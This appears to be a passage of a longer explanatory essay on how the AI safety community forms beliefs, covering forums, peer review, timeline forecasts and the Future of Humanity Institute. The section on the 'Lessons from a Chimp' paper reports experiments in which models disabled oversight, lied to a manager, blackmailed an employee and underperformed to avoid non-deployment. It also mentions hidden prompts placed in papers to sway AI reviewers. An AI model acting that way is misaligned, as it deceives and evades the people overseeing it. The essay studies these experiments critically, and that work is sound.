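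Other rules limit karma's influence. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, so they can reward a good objection even if they think it is wrong. The agreement score does not affect where the comment appears. Moderators decide which new posts are eligible for LessWrong's front page, and they prefer subjects of lasting interest to news, and explanation to persuasion. Every year since 2019, LessWrong users have nominated, reviewed and voted on posts that are at least a year old. The delay gives them time to see whether a popular claim has held up, but the reviewers belong to the same community that first voted on the posts.

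The Alignment Forum admits newcomers only if existing members trust their work. This keeps out people who cannot do the work, but because newcomers build their record on LessWrong, it could also keep out capable critics whose posts LessWrong readers dislike.

### What the publication record shows

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, compared 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum with 707 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before review. The study is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used a language model and a sorting program to group the texts by the similarity of their titles and summaries. They labelled the five resulting groups agent alignment, tool alignment, alignment foundations, AI governance and value alignment. The more theoretical work, including governance, tended to appear on the forum, while applied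 work on agents and language models tended to appear on arXiv. Someone who read only one would have had a lopsided picture of the field.

Authorship was most concentrated in theoretical work, where experiments could do least to settle the questions. In alignment foundations, which tries to clarify the basic concepts, the five most prolific authors had 444 credits on 988 texts, or up to 45% of them (slightly fewer if they wrote some together). In tool alignment, the top five had 75 credits on 593 texts, or at most 13%.

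Kirchner and colleagues also came close to a false finding that alignment papers on arXiv had dropped sharply after 2019, as if researchers had moved to the forum. They suspected that their list, which extended a collection from 2020, had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them. It added 4,621 papers, and the new count grew as fast as the forum's. But the classifier was only moderately accurate: given one alignment paper and one AI paper that alignment researchers had only cited, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. Some of the added papers probably do not belong in the field, so the true growth rate is uncertain.

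Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed the references of 11 influential papers. From 2,783 results they kept 383, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks these papers address into eight types. The most common type was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes AI systems resisting correction or tampering with their own rewards and, in a few papers, human extinction. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of aircraft and other machines, and that equating it with existential risk may drive away researchers who could help.

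Their result depends partly on the search terms. Statisticians have long called a method "robust" if it tolerates bad data, so the search was bound to find many papers on that subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reduced this problem by removing papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. They also left out the forums, and their search ended in November 2023. The review shows that a broad peer-reviewed literature on reliable AI exists, but not that members of the AI safety community wrote or read it.

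Other studies measure how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, which deals with harms from current systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 conference papers. The papers came from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers contained keywords from both subjects. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same field.

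This figure exaggerates the separation because of how the study labels authors. Roytburg and Miller classify people by the keywords in their papers, so writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the safety label. Their labels would therefore tend to match even if they had chosen each other at random. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels to test whether the pattern could be due to chance, but shuffling removes this built-in match and so cannot correct for it. In the same network, 51% of authors had used keywords from both fields, which does not suggest two isolated groups.

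Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when the safety and ethics labels are assigned at random, the same 1% still lie on 52.9% of them. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few AI researchers write with many others, whatever their subject. The distance between the fields is better evidence that they are separate. Five steps from co-author to co-author connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. This gap is modest, and the labelling method may again account for part of it.

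Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss rather than who wrote them. Their ethics collection included every paper from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they combined their earlier collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints. They used a language model to rate how far each of about 3,500 papers engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4% scored low on both. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. Only about 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers rejected the other field outright.

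Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the 95.4% "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. They cannot infer refusal from their count, since someone who studies corrupted images may have no reason to discuss either field's politics. They also don't compare these fields with other neighbouring specialities, whose researchers might ignore each other just as often. The ratings are somewhat uncertain too. When the two researchers checked 272 papers, their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own ratings, so the explanations may have swayed them.

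These studies make the AI safety community look less unusual than its critics suggest. Ethics researchers have their own conferences and referees, yet they ignore AI safety at least as often as safety researchers ignore ethics, so peer review evidently does not make researchers read work from neighbouring fields.

### The dispute over peer review

David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, has asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they do not publish at machine learning conferences. Transformer reports that they tended to give three reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

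None of these reasons implies that peer review would make the research worse. Researchers who talk only to colleagues miss the readers most likely to notice a mistake that all the colleagues share. An academic co-author could help those who don't know how to write a paper. The lack of time is a more serious problem, because the researcher does the writing while other people get most of the benefit. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, compared publication to a public good for this reason. The field may end up with fewer papers than it needs even if every researcher correctly judges that writing one is not worth their own time.

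Speed is a better argument for the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. For someone who expects AGI in two years, that is an eighth of the time left. The argument makes sense if the forecast is right, but it gives the people with the shortest timelines the least reason to submit their work to outside reviewers, who might find that the forecast is wrong.

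Peer review in machine learning is also often poor. Referees are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have had ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML, one of the main conferences, condemned the practice on its ethics page. It also banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a language model. Many machine learning researchers outside AI safety now post their papers online before the conference, and their colleagues have usually seen the important ones by then. By comparison, a LessWrong author can get detailed objections soon after posting, and everyone can read them.

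The doctoral student who questioned deference to the consensus of effective altruists also argued that forum comments cannot replace peer review. Commenters need not be experts and cannot stop a post from appearing, so authors have less reason to take them seriously. If an author and a critic are still arguing after six rounds of replies, hardly anyone is reading, and the post stands. The student also described how a claim can gain acceptance without anyone proving it. Someone posts an intuition, and readers call it worth looking into. After enough people say so, the claim begins to sound plausible, and researchers build on it. The student gave the example of the belief that an AI trained to imitate people would probably kill everyone, and knew of no peer-reviewed defence of it.

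Members sometimes reply that outside referees would not understand work that starts from unfamiliar premises. The student's argument that advanced AI was likely to cause extinction under certain conditions had passed peer review, so referees do not always reject such claims out of hand, but one success does not show how often they reject them. The student proposed that policymakers rely on reviewed work, while researchers keep reading informal posts and turn the important claims into papers. This arrangement suits most subjects, but if a danger is close and the papers take years, policymakers who follow it will act too late.

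The forums' isolation also hinders research. Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models often rediscover existing methods because they do not take part in academic conferences. Krueger thinks that LessWrong users have endorsed arguments that depend on unstated assumptions, for example that AIs will be "rational agents", and that machine learning researchers who notice this conclude that the users are confident and ignorant. Academics who want to check for themselves have a great many blog posts to read, in an unfamiliar vocabulary, and forum users have a similar problem with academic papers.

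Neither side has shown which system lets through more errors. Someone could collect claims that first appeared on the forums years ago and check how many later held up in peer-reviewed papers. The student suggested prediction markets on the same question. The planned alignment journal would combine formal review with readers who know the subject. Its editors come from the alignment community, so it would add an outside check only if they send papers to referees from outside that community.

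### Chimpanzees and scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a detailed warning about weak checks. It compares experiments on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes a human language. An AI system schemes when it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want.

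The ape research began with great success. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 her trainer, Francine Patterson, announced that language was no longer unique to humans. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to confirm this with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. Unlike the others, he documented every interaction between the animal and its trainers and analysed the signs statistically.

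The videos showed trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right sign. In the early 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans had similarly fooled audiences into thinking he could do arithmetic, when he was responding to his trainer's breathing. In one "sentence" of 16 signs, Nim only asked for an orange over and over, without any grammar. A simpler explanation than language was that he signed more or less at random until he got what he wanted. After Terrace published his results, funders abandoned the field.

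Summerfield and colleagues blame several weaknesses for this failure. The idea of talking to animals excited the press and other scientists. The animal researchers loved their animals and could expect fame if they were right. They collected impressive anecdotes without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. They had no clear theory of what would count as language, so they trusted themselves to recognise it.

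Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming. They accept that AI systems could scheme, because training by reward can produce goals nobody intended, models learn from text full of human plots and lies, and AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals without instructions. But they question the experiments published by mid-2025. In one, researchers gave models a goal, told them that nothing else mattered, and let them discover that their developers wanted something different. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to protect their goal. In another, a model managed a fictional share portfolio under pressure to improve its results, and sometimes traded on an insider tip and then lied to its manager about it. In a third, a model blackmailed a fictional employee after reading about his affair.

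Such experiments can show that a model is capable of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish this capability from a propensity to scheme without being instructed to. An instruction to achieve a goal at all costs could work like a trainer's unconscious cue, because it signals what sort of behaviour the situation calls for. To measure propensity, researchers would have to vary the instruction and see how often the model still schemes without it.

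A model's written reasoning is hard to interpret for a related reason. Some researchers treat it as a record of what the model thinks, and quote passages in which the model plans to deceive. But when other researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question, the models often used the hint and mentioned it in only 20–30% of cases. Some people read this as concealment. It could also mean that the written reasoning is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer, in which case the quoted passages are also weaker evidence that the model planned to deceive.

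In a passage that Transformer quotes, Summerfield and colleagues add that a small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers on scheming. Its members belong to a tight-knit community that has argued AGI could come soon, and people who sincerely fear an outcome may see signs of it too readily. That justifies checking the results but not rejecting them. The criticism came from an institute that works on AI safety, and Terrace had begun as an enthusiast, so in both cases people close to a field were able to criticise it.

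One reply on LessWrong correctly argued that red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately look for failures in a system, does not always need a control condition. For example, a single genuine violation refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its written rules. But many readers took the experiments as evidence of how models tend to behave, and researchers need controls and rates to show that.

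Some of the experiments did include comparisons. In one, a model scored lower on a maths test when it was warned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. AI experiments are also easier to check than ape experiments. Another laboratory can run the same prompt thousands of times on the same model, or change one sentence and run it again, whereas nobody could repeat Washoe's upbringing. Researchers studying scheming should therefore be able to correct mistakes faster than ape researchers could, provided that people with different expectations repeat the work.

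The comparison with ape language research cannot show that fears of scheming are mistaken. That research collapsed both because its methods were bad and because apes could not learn grammar, and researchers with bad methods can still reach a true conclusion. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the danger seriously. Researchers can also infer little about later models from their criticism, and have to test those models separately.

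### The research norms proposed in 2026

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of research practice for the field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He distinguishes showing that a system can do something from showing that it will never do something. Most AI researchers report average performance, and a success rate of 99.9% usually counts as excellent. For a safety researcher, the remaining 0.1% may matter most, since it could include a catastrophe. Navaie therefore wants researchers to try to refute every safety claim, and to demand stronger evidence when a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse.

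The code's eight principles include independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories could use its three-level scale to score papers. It also sets out four levels of disclosure, because some details could help people cause harm and others are trade secrets. The code is meant to let outsiders inspect and challenge the evidence for a claim, and it does not certify that an AI system is safe.

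Navaie coded ten alignment papers himself to find out how far current practice falls short, as a pilot for a study of at least thirty. Nine discussed the remaining risks or limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the standard for transparency, and only one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as about 28%.

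The last result is less damning than it looks, because a paper that announces a new finding can hardly cite a replication that nobody else has had time to attempt. Outside audits before publication are possible, but probably uncommon in most sciences too. It would be more informative to take papers several years old and count how many of their central claims other groups have since tested. Navaie also reports a separate audit of eight papers, in which agreement was 0.79 on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement. This suggests that people can apply the scoring consistently, but not that papers with high scores are right more often.

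Researchers' decisions to adopt the code will depend partly on their incentives. Early adopters must spend time on audits and documentation while their rivals publish faster, so Navaie treats adoption as a problem that institutions must solve. A large funder could remove this disadvantage by requiring everyone it supports to follow the code. Outsiders would then have more reason to trust the results, provided the auditors do not depend on the same funder.

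## How three beliefs spread and changed

Votes and citations show how much attention a claim received, but not why anyone accepted it. Members of the AI safety community publish so much of their reasoning that an outsider can often trace a belief through dated texts and see who stated it early, who objected, and what reasons people gave for changing their minds. The texts cannot show whether those reasons were the real ones. If two people reach the same view a year apart, the dates also cannot show whether the later one copied the earlier one or both responded to the same news.

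Three beliefs have been documented for long enough to trace: that the risks of advanced AI deserve a large share of philanthropic money, that AI will transform the world within a few years or decades, and that people should try to slow AI down.

### A funder changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. But he did not think donors could do much good by supporting Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He pressed the point in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the institute (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). They discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Karnofsky compared some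 of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

In 2012 Karnofsky explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He posted it only on LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see it there. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered clearly in writing.

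Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work that way by default, and he thought tools would be much safer. The institute wanted to build an agent with "Friendly" goals. He thought such an agent would be more than 90% likely to cause a catastrophe, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety. He also doubted the institute's competence, partly because it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, over a fifth of that year's budget.

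He supposed that so few experts endorsed the institute because computer scientists had strong counterarguments that they were not bothering to state. His best guess was that these had to do with tools and agents. He checked this claim over the next three years.

Karnofsky (2016) summarised the result in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gave a full account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, people who worked on AI told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal. In 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought arguments much like the institute's to a wide audience. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The published criticisms did not persuade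 Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference in early 2015 convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

He gave other reasons as well. Reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than he had assumed, and deep learning made it harder to see how a system reached its answers. The institute had become better run. He had also come to think more highly of effective altruists and of risky long-term projects in general.

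The account is more convincing than most stories of a changed mind because Karnofsky had published his explanation before he tested it. In June 2014, before the conference, he wrote that he now suspected researchers had no good reason for their inactivity. However, his discovery removed an objection but added little direct evidence of danger. He learned AI researchers' views mainly from friends, a few interviews and a conference on AI risk, which were unlikely to give him a fair sample.

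Karnofsky acknowledged that his new social circle had influenced him, but called it a relatively minor factor. One housemate, Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy, introduced him to other people's views. Otherwise, he reported little social contact with effective altruists but a fair amount through work. Personal contact more broadly mattered more than his answer suggests, because several of his other reasons came from it. He relied on friends for his picture of the AI field, and conversations persuaded him that the leading people at MIRI did not base their case on tiny chances of enormous harm. A recorded discussion between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014), *Conversation on existential risk*, took place in the same month that Open Philanthropy began its investigation.

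None of this shows that he merely adopted his friends' opinions, since people can share good arguments in conversation. But it does mean that a philanthropist in another city might have read the same books and stayed sceptical. The change had large consequences because Open Philanthropy had deliberately given a few individuals, including Karnofsky, great weight in its decisions. He also decided to treat a lack of expert support as weaker evidence against unusual ideas, and attention from the relevant effective altruists as a better reason to look into them. That would make the community's largest funder more likely to consider later ideas from the same community.

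### How biological anchors turned computing power into a date

During 2015 Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform the world. Open Philanthropy later asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to study the question in depth. She posted the result, *Draft report on AI timelines*, on LessWrong on 18 September 2020 (Cotra, 2020). She asked readers not to share it widely in simplified form, because it might contain errors and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

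The report forecasts "transformative AI", software with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra and Filan (2021) explain in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that this means economic growth becomes ten times faster, so the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI could match people at most cognitive work before the economy changed that much, so a forecast of transformative AI can reasonably give a later date than a forecast of AGI.

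Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology that she called "anchors". The lowest equates training with the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁸ operations in her central estimate. The highest counts the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹. The estimates between them are for a neural network of roughly human size and depend on whether it must learn from tasks that last seconds or years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

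She then projected how fast developers would close the gap. Each year they spend more on training, chips become cheaper, and better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. The product of these three trends is the growth in "effective compute". The forecast date is the year when developers can afford as much effective compute as they need. Since the amount they need is uncertain, the model gives a probability for each year. Scott Alexander's explainer *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the main results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

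A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the growth rate. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵, or 10¹² times as many. According to Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra expected growth by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 12/log₁₀(3.6) years, or about 22, ending in 2042. Her own median was later because she also gave weight to higher anchors and expected the size of the economy to limit spending. Measured growth from 2020 to 2025 was a factor of 10.7 a year, which would close the same gap in about 12 years, around 2032.

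Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a program from 2012 had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad goal. In the simplified calculation, using the study's rate unchanged would have shortened the wait from 22 years to 18, and using the later estimate would have shortened it to 13. Her adjustment and her choice of study therefore both contributed to the error. She had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

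David Roodman reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that little research supported the figure for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led Apollo Research, had two more years of data and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for important trends. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. Critics on blogs and forums found the report's weak points, but for several years nobody could show which of them was right.

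In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She now thought that a less capable system could transform the economy, and that developers could train it on short tasks. She attributed most of these changes to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

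Critics have asked whether opinion around her determined both forecasts, since she revised hers in the direction her community was already moving. Alexander doubted this because he considered the study of image recognition the only suitable one at the time, which left her little freedom to pick a convenient number. One critic replied that she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways, since her 2022 post changed about five assumptions and none of the changes was simply faster progress in algorithms. However, she published the revision on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT made short timelines respectable outside the community. The few posts both sides cite are equally consistent with honest reconsideration and with social influence she did not notice.

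It is also unclear how far Open Philanthropy relied on the report. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that mistaken long timelines had determined its funding. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant depended on roughly these views. He was not a neutral witness, because MIRI had wanted the money, but he asked others to correct him. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, remembered that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the report's forecast. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another member of the movement, had seen such reports as earnest attempts to reason in public. These replies concern what people believed, but Yudkowsky had asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT. Only grant records and internal documents could settle that question.

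### *AI 2027* and its critics

The community's best-known forecast had become far more alarming by April 2025, when Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2027*. It describes, month by month, how AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and takes over most of the economy within a year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Alexander wrote much of the text. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year and their median estimate was later, but readers took the earlier date from the title.

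Part of the supporting forecast extrapolated from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. This length had been doubling at a fairly steady pace. The authors gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a forum user called titotal published a long critique of the model, and this curve was one of its main targets.

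Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 6/0.1 months, or five years. A system that needs ten doublings to automate a programmer's work gets there in 39 months. If the job turns out to be a thousand times longer, which requires about ten more doublings, the system still needs only 53 months. With a steady doubling time of six months, those ten extra doublings would add five years instead of 14 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve, and titotal argued that there was little evidence for this one.

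The authors corrected some problems. Eli Lifland, who was responsible for much of the timelines work, released a revised model on 8 June, after titotal had written most of the critique. titotal thought it answered some of the objections but not most of them. Supporters also defended the forecast by arguing that an imperfect model is better than none. That is true for someone who has to plan and understands how uncertain the model is. It is a weaker defence when the model persuades people who never see its assumptions, and 80,000 Hours made *AI 2027* the subject of the first video on a new channel for the general public.

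The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as confirmation that arguments about AI catastrophe need traditional peer review. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal's critique was the peer review, and that the system had worked. A capable and unfriendly reader had examined the model in detail within three months, which few journals could match. But the critique came after the story had spread, and many people who heard the date probably never heard about the problems.

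The authors then revised the forecast repeatedly. Within months of publication they had pushed their central dates back to about 2029, and at the end of 2025 they replaced the original model with a new one. In January 2026 they published a post to clear up confusion about these revisions. By then they expected superintelligence around the early or mid-2030s. Kokotajlo and Lifland were both very uncertain, and each put more than a century between the date by which superintelligence had a 10% chance of having arrived and the date by which it had a 90% chance. In April 2026, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

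Public revisions of this kind are a good sign, because people who only wanted to frighten others would have had little reason to postpone the date. But frequent revisions make it harder to know how much weight to give the latest one. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* asked whether the estimates could swing widely on little new data, and they could if the curve is as sensitive as the original one.

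### How many of the forecasts were independent

Forecasts of AI timelines look like a large body of evidence, but several of the best known come from the same model.

| Forecast | Median | Event | Relation to earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute staff, 2017 | 2034 | AGI | made before Cotra's report |
| Cotra, 2020 | about 2050 | transformative AI | new model |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020s | about 2030 | AGI | Cotra's spreadsheet with other inputs |
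| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | transformative AI | her own model, revised |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | 2043 | AGI | Cotra's model, with AI speeding up AI research |
| John Crox, 2025 | 2030 | AGI | Davidson's model with newer data |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | late 2020s | superhuman AI | METR's trend, with a similar forecast of computing power |

Kokotajlo has said his work builds directly on Cotra's. He went through her spreadsheet, changed each number to one he thought more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. He once argued that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on her model. Yudkowsky objected that if the same spreadsheet can produce 2030 or 2050, people may simply choose the inputs that give the date they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that intuition is still central.

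These people adopted Cotra's assumption that progress depends mainly on effective compute, but they did not copy her date, since their medians are up to two decades apart. If the assumption is wrong, the forecasts by Cotra, Kokotajlo, Davidson and Crox are all wrong, so Kokotajlo's and Crox's medians of about 2030 should not count as independent confirmations of that date. The assumption has held up well so far, because AI has improved largely as developers used more computation. METR's trend is partly independent evidence, since it measures what AI systems can do rather than what went into training them.

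The oldest forecast in the table is the best evidence that short timelines did not originate with Cotra's critics. In his reply to Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reported an exercise in which colleagues plotted their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's answers. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with five of the eight between 2032 and 2035. The colleagues could not copy one another during the exercise, but they worked at the same institute and had probably discussed the subject before. According to MacAskill, a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines that year, and AlphaGo's success at Go had alarmed people. The cluster could reflect shared conversations, shared news or both.

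Published texts also leave out what people chose to keep private. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two or so people who advised Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded secrecy because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to build but not that it was dangerous. This is one anonymous recollection, but if such secrecy was common, part of the apparent shift towards short timelines came from people starting to say what they already thought, and anyone who deferred to the published forecasts in 2020 was relying on an unrepresentative set.

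Not everyone accepts that events have refuted the 2020 forecast. Matthew Barnett, who also forecasts AI progress, pointed out that the forecast was about a tenfold increase in economic growth. He still considers about 2050 reasonable for that, and his own median is around 2045. Some of the apparent shift from the 2050s to 2030 is therefore due to a change in what is being forecast.

### From winning the race to slowing it

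The same worry about encouraging competitors shaped early attitudes to slowing AI down. For many years the community's main proposals were to solve alignment first or to build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. In 2012 Karnofsky described the Singularity Institute's goal as developing both AI and a theory of friendliness ahead of everyone else. He found this implausible, and suggested that if people might launch unsafe agents in a race for power, security measures to stop them would help more than a theory they would ignore.

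Yudkowsky had given the standard reason against a general slowdown in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He considered any strategy that required everyone to cooperate unworkable, since a single group could defeat it by refusing. Others thought a slowdown would be unwise even if it was possible, because the most careful developers might be the only ones to comply, or because governments would regulate clumsily. A reader of Cotra's 2022 revision, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, expected attempts to regulate AI and thought they could delay it, but was "quite pessimistic about heavy-handed government regulation".

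Katja Grace challenged this attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022. She thought people who feared a catastrophe had dismissed slowing down, the most obvious response, without examining it. She pointed out that societies have slowed or abandoned other valuable technologies, including human cloning and, in many countries, nuclear power. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race. A country that stops building ordinary weapons may lose to one that continues. But if the AI is likely to kill everyone no matter who builds it, winning the race is worth much less, and a rival who understands the danger also has a reason to stop.

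Her examples show that slowing a technology is sometimes possible. They are weaker evidence about AI, because AI promises larger and quicker profits than cloning and is harder to monitor than a power station. But her argument required only that some delay was possible and worthwhile, whereas critics had often treated a slowdown as all or nothing.

Three months later the idea reached the general public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the open letter that followed the 2015 conference, called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Signatories included Russell, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The leading companies did not pause this training.

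OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay and GPT-4 about a week before the letter. This new evidence of what AI could do gave many people a reason to worry at the same time, and some of the signatories had careers and reputations that did not depend on the forums. The sequence of events therefore doesn't establish that Grace persuaded the community and the community persuaded everyone else. To separate her influence from the effect of the new systems, we would need to know who had read the essay and what they had thought about a slowdown before ChatGPT appeared.

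Yudkowsky's case shows that people can support a slowdown without becoming more hopeful that it will work. A week after the letter, he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He still expected cooperation to be very difficult, but he had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, so a strategy he had once called unworkable now looked better than the alternatives. Shorter timelines also strengthen the case for a slowdown, since they leave less time for research and make each year of delay more valuable. If someone adopted a short timeline from others and then came to favour a slowdown, both opinions would rest partly on the same second-hand forecast.

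By 2024 most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey seemed to favour a pause or a slowdown. In July 2026 staff at AI companies also endorsed part of the case in *Pacing the Frontier*. Their support carries some weight because they could lose money and interesting work in a slowdown, and because they see the technology before outsiders do. But many of the companies' safety researchers came from the community, so the endorsement is not fully independent of it. It would be stronger evidence that the belief had spread if it came mostly from staff who build and sell the models and have never worked on safety.

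## Two local communities: Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area

Many of the community's beliefs took shape face to face in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Karnofsky took AI risk more seriously after he moved to San Francisco, and Ord's colleagues plotted their forecasts of AGI at a single institute in Oxford. The Oxford hub developed inside a university and had to follow its rules. The Bay Area hub is not part of a university, and its members live and work within a few miles of companies that build the most advanced AI.

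### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute began with a gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, and Bostrom persuaded the university to spend a small part of it on research into humanity's long-term prospects. That money funded the first three of the institute's nearly nineteen years.

Sandberg (2024), who joined the institute in January 2006, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, from his own perspective and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. Ough spoke to critics as well as staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, but his magazine receives money from Coefficient Giving, which was also the institute's largest funder. The university answered his detailed questions only with its public statement.

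The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. At first Bostrom could pay only three researchers, who had to work on whatever subjects would attract grants. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, for which they had EU money. According to Sandberg, they produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters in under two years, though some of this work mainly served to satisfy a grant or the academics around them. Faculty members from outside the institute also sat on its appointment panels. These constraints frustrated the staff, but they also meant that people who did not share the institute's outlook regularly judged its work and recruits.

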